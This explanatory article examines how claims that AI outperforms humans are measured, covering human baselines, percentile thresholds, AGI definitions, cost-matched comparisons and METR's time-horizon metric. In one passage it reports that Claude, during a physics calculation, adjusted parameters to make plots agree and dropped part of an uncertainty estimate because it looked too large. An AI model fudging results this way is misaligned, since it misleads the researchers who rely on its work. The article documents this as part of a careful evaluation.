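# Whether AI now outperforms humans at research assistance and most cognitive tasks, and how to measure it

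## What it means to say AI outperforms humans

Claims that artificial intelligence (AI) outperforms humans compare a computer system's work with that of some group of people, and they vary widely in strength. A modest claim is that AI systems are better research assistants than graduate students. Research assistance means doing tasks such as reviewing literature, writing code, analysing data and running experiments for a researcher who has already set the question. A far stronger claim is that AI is better than the top humans in every domain, or soon will be. The modest claim could be true for years without the stronger one being true.

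People move easily between claiming that AI outperforms humans at research assistance and claiming that it does so at most cognitive tasks, because both claims are usually stated without their conditions. In *Vibe physics*, a March 2026 essay, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz rated the language models of late 2025 at the level of a second-year graduate student and anticipated AI that would outperform people "in every domain" in about ten years. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a lecture at Emory University, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) began with research and teaching assistants and moved on to graduate students and then faculty within a few sentences.

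### Five blanks

A complete claim that AI outperforms humans specifies five things: the task, the group of people the AI is compared with, the time, money or computing power each side may use, the grader who judges the results, and, if there are several tasks, the rule for combining the results into one verdict. Changing any of these can make a true claim false.

The comparison also needs to specify the AI system. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. Developers usually run a model in a scaffold (also called a "harness"), software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. With a scaffold, the model can work as an agent, using tools and taking many steps towards a goal without a new prompt at each step. Schwartz found that switching from a web chat to Claude Code, a scaffold that lets Anthropic's Claude models open files and run commands, made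 a big difference.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend judging the model and its built-in tools together. This is because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together, and testing the model alone would not show how the product performs in use. Burnell and colleagues concede that the same model then counts as more intelligent inside better software, as if a person became smarter by picking up a calculator. They argue that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools as the AI.

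Schwartz fills in most of the blanks in his essay. The task was a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force. Physicists describe the debris from a particle collision with a single number, and the standard approximations break down at one point in that number's distribution. The task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose it because second-year students get projects of this kind, with established methods and a clear endpoint, and because he could check each step. The experiment did not test the kind of work more advanced students do, in which they choose their own direction.

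When Schwartz gave the frontier models the whole assignment in one prompt, all of them failed. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only with coaching. Schwartz had Claude and two rival models draft and merge a plan, asked Claude to break it into 102 smaller tasks, and supervised the work through more than 110 drafts. The project took two weeks, more than 40 hours of computing on a local machine, about 36 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and a professor's close attention.

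Schwartz also did the grading, which was hard. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree and had dropped part of an uncertainty estimate because it looked too large. The formula the whole paper relied on was wrong, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm where the error was.

The comparison with humans is weak because no student did the same calculation. Schwartz estimated that he and a second-year student would have needed one to two years, and that he alone would have needed three to five months. The case therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that under expert supervision Claude could produce a publishable paper in two weeks on the kind of problem second-year students receive. Schwartz also estimated that his research went ten times faster with Claude, but that compares a professor working with Claude to one working without it, not Claude to a student.

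Looser versions of the comparison are common. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes scientists who liken AI to "a very good graduate student" who answers in minutes instead of a week. They have in mind brainstorming, finding out what is known about a new topic, trying out proofs and refining a formulation. These are part of a student's work, but comparing outputs leaves out that the student is also learning to recognise a good question and to tell which results need more work before publication.

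### Benchmarks and human baselines

Researchers measure AI performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. To tell whether an AI outperforms humans, they also need a human baseline, the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same test. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the test to a large sample of people under the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. Researchers can then look for a crossover, the point at which an AI system's performance on a stated task first exceeds that of a stated group under stated conditions.

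Many published baselines leave those conditions out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for the people.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what developers should disclose about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Under the standard, developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

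### The ladder of claims

Suppose the budget and the grader are settled, so that every piece of work gets a score. Write A(t) for the AI's score on task t, and h(t) for the score of a person h on the same task. For a group of people H, let Q(p, H, t) be the p-th percentile of the group's scores on task t, the score that p per cent of the group do not exceed. The lowest claim on the ladder concerns a single task:

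A(t) > Q(p, H, t)

With p at 50, the AI beats the median member of the group; with p at 90, it beats at least nine in ten. The middle claim takes a set of tasks T and asks for the same result on most of them:

A(t) > Q(p, H, t) for more than half of the tasks t in T

An author who means more than a bare majority can put a larger share, say 90 per cent, in place of "half". The top claim drops both allowances:

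A(t) > h(t) for every task t in T and every person h in H

An AI that meets the top claim beats whoever in the group is best at each task. If the group and the tasks stay the same, the top claim implies the others at any percentile. It doesn't imply them for a different group, because an AI could beat every first-year student at everything and still do worse than the median professor.

A small example with invented scores out of 100 shows how far apart the claims can be.

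| Task | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Human median | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing literature | 60 | 70 | 55 | 80 | 65 | 90 |
| Analysing data | 75 | 50 | 85 | 65 | 70 | 88 |
| Designing an experiment | 65 | 60 | 70 | 92 | 67.5 | 75 |

The AI beats the median person on all three tasks and beats everyone on two of them. Its average is 84.3, and the best average among the four people is Dev's 79. Someone could truthfully write that the AI "outperforms every human tested" if they meant on average. But the strongest claim, that the AI beats everyone on every task, is false because Dev designs better experiments. How much that one score should count depends on the rule for combining tasks.

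Dev is the best all-round researcher of the four, but scores below the median at analysing data. "Better than the best researcher" is therefore a lower bar than "better than the best person at each task", which means beating several specialists, each at their own best task.

The top claim is also much easier to refute than to confirm, because one person like Dev is enough to refute it. A fifth volunteer could raise the best human score but never lower it, so we can learn little about the best people alive from a sample of four. Burnell and colleagues face this problem even with large samples. They considered requiring an AI to match the highest human score in the sample, but noted that it is difficult to put a margin of error on a maximum. Their strictest example uses the 99th percentile instead, and even then they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. The AI's score can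 also vary widely between attempts, so a claim should be clear about whether A(t) is the average attempt or the best of several.

The theoretical physicist Antoine Tilloy (2026) reaches a verdict that follows the same pattern as the table in *The short age of dragon riders*. He writes that since about August 2026, publicly available models "in a proper harness" have been stronger than most theoretical physicists at most technical tasks, including most of what doctoral students in the field did day to day. He also writes that these models are worse than the best researchers at coming up with good questions and at finding a way out of a dead end. He is therefore making the middle claim, with p at about 50 and technical work as the set of tasks, and denying the top claim when the set also includes choosing questions. This is one expert's judgment, based largely on his own problems, and he offers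 no measured human baseline.

### Published thresholds

Several groups have written down thresholds of their own, mostly as definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The idea of stating them in percentiles goes back to Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". They had noticed that an older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, leaves open which tasks and which people. Their answer was a scale of five performance levels:

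- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults
- Superhuman: better than 100 per cent of humans

The percentiles above the Emerging level count only "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill in question. An AI's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. In the later DeepMind proposal, Burnell and colleagues instead compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard. On a programming task, the median person in DeepMind's later sample would be unable to program, so the 50th percentile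 is much easier to reach there than on the 2023 scale.

Morris and colleagues rate each system as narrow or general, which matches the lower two steps of the ladder. A narrow rating covers one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks. A general rating requires a system to reach the stated level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 they rated Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as superhuman narrow systems. They placed that year's chatbots at the Emerging level of the general category.

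They declined to set the share of tasks that counts as general, but expected it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. Even their highest general level, artificial superintelligence, therefore requires an AI to outperform every human on most tasks, not all.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a high bar that it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, defines this as AIs that are "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks". The group's April definition, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), was "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which required AIs only to match experts and explicitly excluded physical work. The November update also describes these systems as able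 to automate all white-collar work, so the group probably still has non-physical tasks in mind. Both definitions allow exceptions by saying "virtually all", but neither specifies how many.

Lifland and colleagues also use a narrower threshold for AI research, the Superhuman AI Researcher. An AI meets it, roughly, when a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This threshold compares whole workforces, in effect by which one an employer would choose.

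The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a third, more specific standard. The institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it may cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard stays the same even if professionals later improve, perhaps with AI's help. The criterion for judging the outcome is whether more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

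This is the middle claim with p at 90 and the share of tasks at 90 per cent, applied to each occupation separately. The definition is still ambiguous, because an employee at the 90th percentile overall may not be at the 90th percentile on each task, as Dev's data analysis showed. A footnote to the same article also defines the threshold differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A panelist who had that version in mind would be forecasting a harder event.

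A definition of AI outperforming humans can cover every task without requiring AI to beat the best human, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes a definition of "High-Level Machine Intelligence" as unaided machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This seems to include physical work, but it does not specify which workers the machines must outperform.

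The thresholds also can't be put in a single order of difficulty. Forecasts based on the Forecasting Research Institute's main definition and the AI Futures Project's are forecasts of different events, because an AI could meet either definition without meeting the other. It could meet only the first if it beat nine professionals in ten and lost to the tenth. It could meet only the second if it cost more than five times as much as human labour, if its developer kept it in-house, or if its few remaining failures all fell within one occupation.

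## Choosing the humans to compare with

Whether an AI beats humans on a test depends on who those humans were and how they worked, but scores are often published without these details. In the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 per cent of the reports gave a human score without the number of people it was based on. Such omissions had already caused problems for researchers working with an earlier generation of language models.

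### The "superhuman" reading scores

*SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a set of English comprehension tests on which language models at the time trailed people by nearly 20 points. By early 2023, the leading systems outscored people on six of the ten tasks on its leaderboard, and many researchers called results like these superhuman. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

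The AI systems answered every question, but on six of the ten tasks the human score came from a random sample of 100. For BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading task, that was 3 per cent of the test set. People scored 89.0 on it, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4. The margin of error on a score of 89 from 100 questions is about six points either way, so the human sample was too small to establish a lead of 3.4 points.

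Pay varied widely too. Workers on one task, ReCoRD, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while the benchmark's creators paid $23.75 for the tasks they ran themselves. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest the low wage could explain part of the gap between people and machines on ReCoRD.

Some of the answer keys were faulty. One question asked what causes a moving object's motion to change, and the key marked "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. No careful reader would treat those answers differently, but a system trained on similar data can pick up accidental patterns that match the key.

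The rules for scoring people also differed between tests. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score was based on a majority vote of several workers, but on one it was an average of individual scores. On SQuAD1.1, another reading test, researchers treated one worker's answer as the human answer and marked it against the other workers' answers, which probably understated human performance.

Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence that AI systems understood language better than people, and that nobody had shown the reverse. The systems they discussed are long obsolete, but a human baseline collected today can have the same faults.

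### Recruiting and testing people

Researchers who build an expert baseline have to decide who counts as an expert. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks relevant to biosecurity, required recruits to have a doctorate in molecular biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Recruits also needed at least a year of laboratory experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming, and the researchers checked their CVs.

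*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests whether AI can use protein-design software, used 11 researchers with a doctorate or at least five years' experience as its human baseline. The recruiters preferred people who had used such software, but only seven of the 11 had. The other four may have been learning the software during the test, which would lower the human score and make it a poor guide to how experts who use the software every day would perform.

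Experts also do worse outside their own speciality. In an invented sample report in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, microbiologists average 71.2 per cent on one topic and 58.3 per cent on another. An AI scoring 65 per cent would score below these experts on the first topic and above them on the second. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, therefore matched each participant's field to the questions. About three quarters of the participants had doctorates.

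Incentives affect how hard people try. If people make little effort, the baseline is too low and the AI looks more capable than it is. ABC-Bench paid $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. Someone who took all five hours earned $40 an hour, while someone who finished in two earned $100 an hour, so the fee rewarded speed more than quality. The sample report in STREAM instead describes paying $200 an hour plus a bonus that rises with the score.

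Preparation matters for the same reason. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI designs experiments, paid its experts for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they began. Researchers must also decide how much time to allow for the test itself, although METR, a group that evaluates AI agents, times its experts to measure how long the tasks take.

The *HumanVQA* experiment shows that testing conditions alone can greatly change how many AI models outperform people. Its 153 participants answered questions about images. In one condition, they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Accuracy among the online participants was 66.9 per cent in the first condition and 81.0 per cent in the second. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 outperformed people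 in the first condition and six outperformed people in the second.

Participants could not zoom in under either condition, which mattered on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images. The V\* paper reported a human score of 99 per cent, but participants in *HumanVQA* scored at most 61 per cent on a sample of 96 of its questions, even with only two answers to choose from. The comparison is approximate because the question sets and answer formats differed. Still, a model that scored 80 per cent would be far below the first baseline and far above the second.

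### Average, vote or best attempt

Researchers have to combine the participants' results into a single human score. They can average individual scores, take a majority vote on each question, or keep the best attempt. A majority vote measures the group's performance, which is often better than that of its individual members.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports both individual and majority scores. On Hidden Agenda, a 60-question test of spotting deception, individuals averaged 77.8 per cent, the AI scored 81.7 per cent and the human majority vote scored 83.3 per cent. The majority vote therefore beat the AI by one question. Each AI answer was the most common of 20 responses from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, so comparing it with one person's single answer would favour the AI.

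Keeping the best attempt sets a higher bar, and simple probability shows how much higher. Suppose researchers draw n experts at random from a large pool, test each once and keep the best score. Write each expert's percentile in the pool as a number between 0 and 1. Because the draw is random, the chance that any one expert is at or below the level u is simply u. The best of them is at or below u only if all n are, so

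P(best ≤ u) = uⁿ

The expected position of the best expert is then

E(best) = ∫₀¹ (1 − uⁿ) du = n/(n + 1)

If n points are placed at random between 0 and 1, they divide the range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one gap lies above the highest point. The best of three experts is therefore expected to stand at the 75th percentile, and the best of 99 at the 99th.

The table adds an invented test on which the pool's scores follow a bell curve, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10.

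| Experts tested | Expected percentile of the best | Expected best score | Chance of including anyone from the top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 60.0 | 1% |
| 2 | 67th | 65.6 | 2% |
| 3 | 75th | 68.5 | 3% |
| 10 | 91st | 75.4 | 10% |
| 99 | 99th | 85.0 | 63% |

An AI that scored 72 on this test would typically beat the best of three experts but lose to the best of ten from the same pool.

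These are averages, and small samples vary widely around them. With three experts, there is a one in eight chance that all of them come from the bottom half of the pool. The best of the three will be below the 37th percentile one time in 20, and above the 98th equally often. Even with 99 experts, there is a 37 per cent chance that none comes from the top 1 per cent. Researchers would need 299 experts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from that group.

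A claim to have beaten "top humans" needs far more support than a win over the best of a few recruits. Beating the best of three random experts roughly corresponds to p = 75 on the ladder of claims, which means beating about 75% of experts. Jaffe and Sherburn compare AI with the best human attempt on each task, and their 24 experts covered eight tasks, an average of three per task. That baseline is demanding by the field's standards, but it doesn't identify the best people in the field.

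Luck also affects the comparison. If a person's score varies from day to day, the formula ranks attempts rather than people, and the best attempt may come from an ordinary expert on a good day. The AI can benefit from luck too. Suppose an AI is exactly as good as the experts and its scores vary in the same way. If researchers keep the best of ten AI runs and the best of three human attempts, the AI wins 10 times in 13, because each of the 13 attempts is equally likely to be the best. A fair test compares averages, or the best of equal numbers of attempts. ABC-Bench compares each model's mean over ten runs with the mean expert score.

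Recruited experts are also not a random sample, and the selection can favor stronger or weaker people. SuperGLUE used only workers who had scored at or above the median in training. If training scores ranked people perfectly, the best of three workers from that upper half would on average be near the 88th percentile of the original pool. But the leading specialists in a field may have little interest in a few hours of paid testing. The formula gives the best recruit's place among people who would have agreed to take part, and researchers rarely know how that group compares with the whole profession.

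Most research skills have no established ranking of people. When a skill does have one, researchers can avoid the problem of whom to choose by comparing the AI with the top-ranked person. IBM did this in chess when its computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov.

### What a report should disclose

*Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) calls for higher standards, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites it as a source on several common weaknesses. Samples are often too small, recruitment can favour some kinds of people over others, and researchers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare. Some developers also describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. To avoid too small a sample, researchers can do a power calculation before the study to work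 out how many people they need to detect a difference of a given size.

STREAM turns concerns like these into reporting requirements at two levels, a minimum and a fuller standard.

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Margin of error, reasons for the summary chosen, and differences from the AI's test |
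| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How participants were motivated, and time spent on a typical question |
| If there is no baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the AI's score | Details supporting the reason, and the main uncertainties of the alternative |

The standard gives two main reasons for having no human baseline. A human test may be infeasible, for example because it is illegal or too expensive, or it may be uninformative because weaker models already score far above experts. Developers can then compare their model with other AI models or ask experts to set thresholds. According to the standard, repeated comparison with other models can hide a steady rise in ability, since each new model may look only slightly better than the last.

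*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but coverage was inconsistent and all three omitted a few items. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a report could meet the standard in full and still use a weak human baseline, such as four poorly paid volunteers.

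### Should the humans have AI?

Many baselines exclude AI help. ABLE had participants install browser extensions that block AI-generated search results. ABC-Bench took screenshots of participants' work and compared their submissions with answers from AI models. However, it can be hard to decide which AI help to exclude. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but an AI agent wrote the code for everyone.

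Barring human participants from using AI is hard to reconcile with Burnell and colleagues' recommendation that people should have the same tools as the AI. It also makes the test less like ordinary work, since many researchers now use AI every day.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the field should shift its focus from contests between AI and people to teams of people and AI. One reason is that developers build what benchmarks reward, so tests of AI working alone encourage systems that replace workers instead of making them more productive. Another is that these tests overlook abilities that matter in joint work, such as asking clarifying questions, expressing uncertainty and adapting to a partner's expertise. They cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that the most accurate AI can be a worse partner than a less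 accurate one because people struggle to predict its behaviour.

Tests of human-AI teams are slower and more expensive than standalone tests, and their results depend on how skilled the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and would use standalone tests for quick screening, simulated people for early work on collaboration, and real participants only for systems close to release. They agree that it is legitimate to ask how well AI performs alone, but object to treating that as the only question.

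Their objection concerns what researchers ought to measure, and it doesn't change what a claim that AI outperforms humans means. Let H be the score of people working alone, A the score of the AI alone and T the score of people working with the AI. There are then three separate findings:

- A > H: the AI outperforms unaided people.
- T > H: people do better with the AI than without it.
- T > A: people still add something to the AI's work.

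All three can be true at once. A study that measures only H and T shows whether the AI is useful, but not whether it would have done as well without human help. Anyone who claims that AI can replace people therefore needs a test of the AI alone. A test of whether AI has passed human ability should compare it with unaided people. An employer who wants to know whether staff who already use AI still improve the result should compare the AI alone with people using AI.

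Kulveit and colleagues propose a trial that would measure all three scores. It would compare four ways of fixing real problems from open-source software projects: programmers alone, AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. Before and after this work, participants would also attempt a separate set of problems without help, to show whether working with AI had improved their own skills.

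The evidence on whether human-AI teams beat AI alone is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the human was stronger, teaming up helped by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. These averages may not apply to current systems, because most of the AI systems tested were simple classifiers from before today's language models, and results varied widely between experiments.

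Research on language models has been somewhat more favourable to human-AI teams. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly on their own, and those working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved on their solo results even on questions the AI couldn't solve, so they were not simply copying its answers.

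Xu and colleagues found almost no benefit from combining separate human and AI answers when the AI was the newer GPT-5-mini. Using each side's stated confidence to choose between the answers gave a score of 69.3 per cent, against 68.9 for the AI alone. There was little to gain, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. When the researchers showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure, human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. Most of that gain came from people accepting correct suggestions.

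A larger follow-up found more to gain from combining human and AI judgments, but no more success in doing so. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions about topics such as unsafe plans and deception by AI. Committees of three workers scored 62.5 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 65.3. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0. Even with the best method for each set-up picked after the fact, the combined judgments averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

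Committees that had help from the AI were also less likely to catch its mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6 per cent for committees that saw three possible answers from Sonnet. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the difference. The near tie between people and AI is partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers chose sets of questions on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent.

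On questions like these, where the AI is at least as good as the people, giving people AI seems to move their answers towards the AI's. Assisted people's scores would then largely measure the AI again, which is a good reason to include an unaided group in any test of whether AI has passed human ability. But both studies used mostly short questions and workers recruited online, and experts on long projects may add much more, as Schwartz did when he supervised Claude's physics calculation.

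## Limits on time and money, and task length as a measure

The time and money each side may spend can also decide who wins a test. AI agents tend to score well early and then stop improving, while people start slowly but keep gaining, so AI agents can win a test at small budgets and lose it at large ones.

### When the score curves cross

The first clear case was *RE-Bench* (2024), METR's benchmark of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. METR compared the scores of the best AI agents of the time with those of 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

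| Total time per problem | Who scored higher |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | AI, by a factor of four |
| 8 hours | Experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours | Experts, by a factor of two |

The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, with only the best one counted, so the last row doesn't describe anyone working on one problem for 32 hours. Even so, someone could truthfully report from the same test that AI beats experts four to one, or that experts beat AI two to one.

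In later work on the cost of AI agents, METR (2026) points to the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. METR explains the pattern with what it calls the apple-picking model. Suppose an agent gets more out of $1,000 than a person does. If agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, the first run will find most of them and a second run will add little. A person works more slowly but can find improvements that the agent can't. The model also implies that an agent will do worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

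Cunningham (2026) argues more generally in *Expenditure on Agents* that, broadly speaking, agents can either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. There are few tasks that an agent can do but a person can do more cheaply, so extra spending on an agent soon stops helping.

The returns to spending on recent agents fall off faster than the returns to spending on people, but METR expects this to change at some point. If AI started ahead on a problem and its returns fell off no faster than people's, it would stay ahead at every budget.

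### Matching by cost

Hours are a poor unit for comparing agents with people because agents work faster, many copies can run at once, and both may need expensive computing to test their ideas. METR therefore adds up the dollar cost of human labour, the agent's use of its model and the computing for experiments. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it.

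An invented example shows how this works. Suppose experts make a program 1 per cent faster for every $2,500. With a budget of b thousand dollars, their improvement in per cent is

H(b) = 0.4b

Suppose an agent improves the program quickly at first but can never make it more than 1.2 per cent faster:

A(b) = 1.2(1 − e^(−2b))

| Budget | Agent's improvement | Experts' improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
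| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 1.2% | 4.0% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is about $3,000, but a sensible buyer would switch to the experts after spending about $900, because beyond that each extra dollar buys less from the agent than from them. At that point the program is 1 per cent faster, an improvement that would have cost $2,500 in expert labour, so the agent has saved about $1,600. METR considers this saving a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon, but harder to estimate.

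METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

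Six AI models then started from the record version of March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came only from picking out lucky runs, and disappeared when METR timed the final programs again. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, so human experts were better value on this problem at any larger budget.

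The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and an error in it changes the horizon. If the experts in the invented example cost twice as much, the agent's expenditure horizon doubles to about $6,000, but the improvement is still 1.2 per cent because the agent had already stopped making progress. METR gives a similar reason for trusting its estimate of how much agents can improve the program more than the exact dollar figure.

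Other features of the trial could make the agents look worse or better than they are. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better scaffold would waste less. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on this contest, and if they do, the results would overstate how well the agents handle new problems. The trial also leaves out experts who use agents, who might outperform both experts and agents working alone. Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier instead compares experts and agents by the computing time each needs to reach the same score.

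### METR's time horizon

Plotting a full curve for people is expensive, and many benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline or only one at a single time limit. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, needs less data. It measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks.

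The first step is to time people on the tasks. The shortest 66 take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a suite of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. The seven RE-Bench problems count as eight hours each. A typical task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, and write a program that converts it.

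The people were skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeeded, one in one hour and the other in four, the length would be two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length instead.

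AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the researchers set a pass mark to represent human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0, to each agent's results. With t as the length of a task, the agent's chance of success is

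p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The fit gives the values of β and h that best match the agent's successes and failures. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because at t = h the exponent is zero and p is one half.

If the fit for some agent gives h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6, a 15-minute task is three halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 3 = −1.8 and the chance of success is 86 per cent. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the chance is 23 per cent. At the 80 per cent horizon, p is 0.8, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and t is about 24 minutes. The agent's 80 per cent horizon is about a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found in real models.

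On this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimate was 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed between the two estimates, and METR attributes most of the change in results to the new tasks and to chance. A horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks used to measure it.

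The expanded set soon became too easy for AI as well. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because few tasks were still hard enough for the model, which solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In May, METR warned on its dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

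METR responded in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended, including some that test judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In the update, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

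The estimated doubling time is much more stable than the estimated horizons of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons of individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

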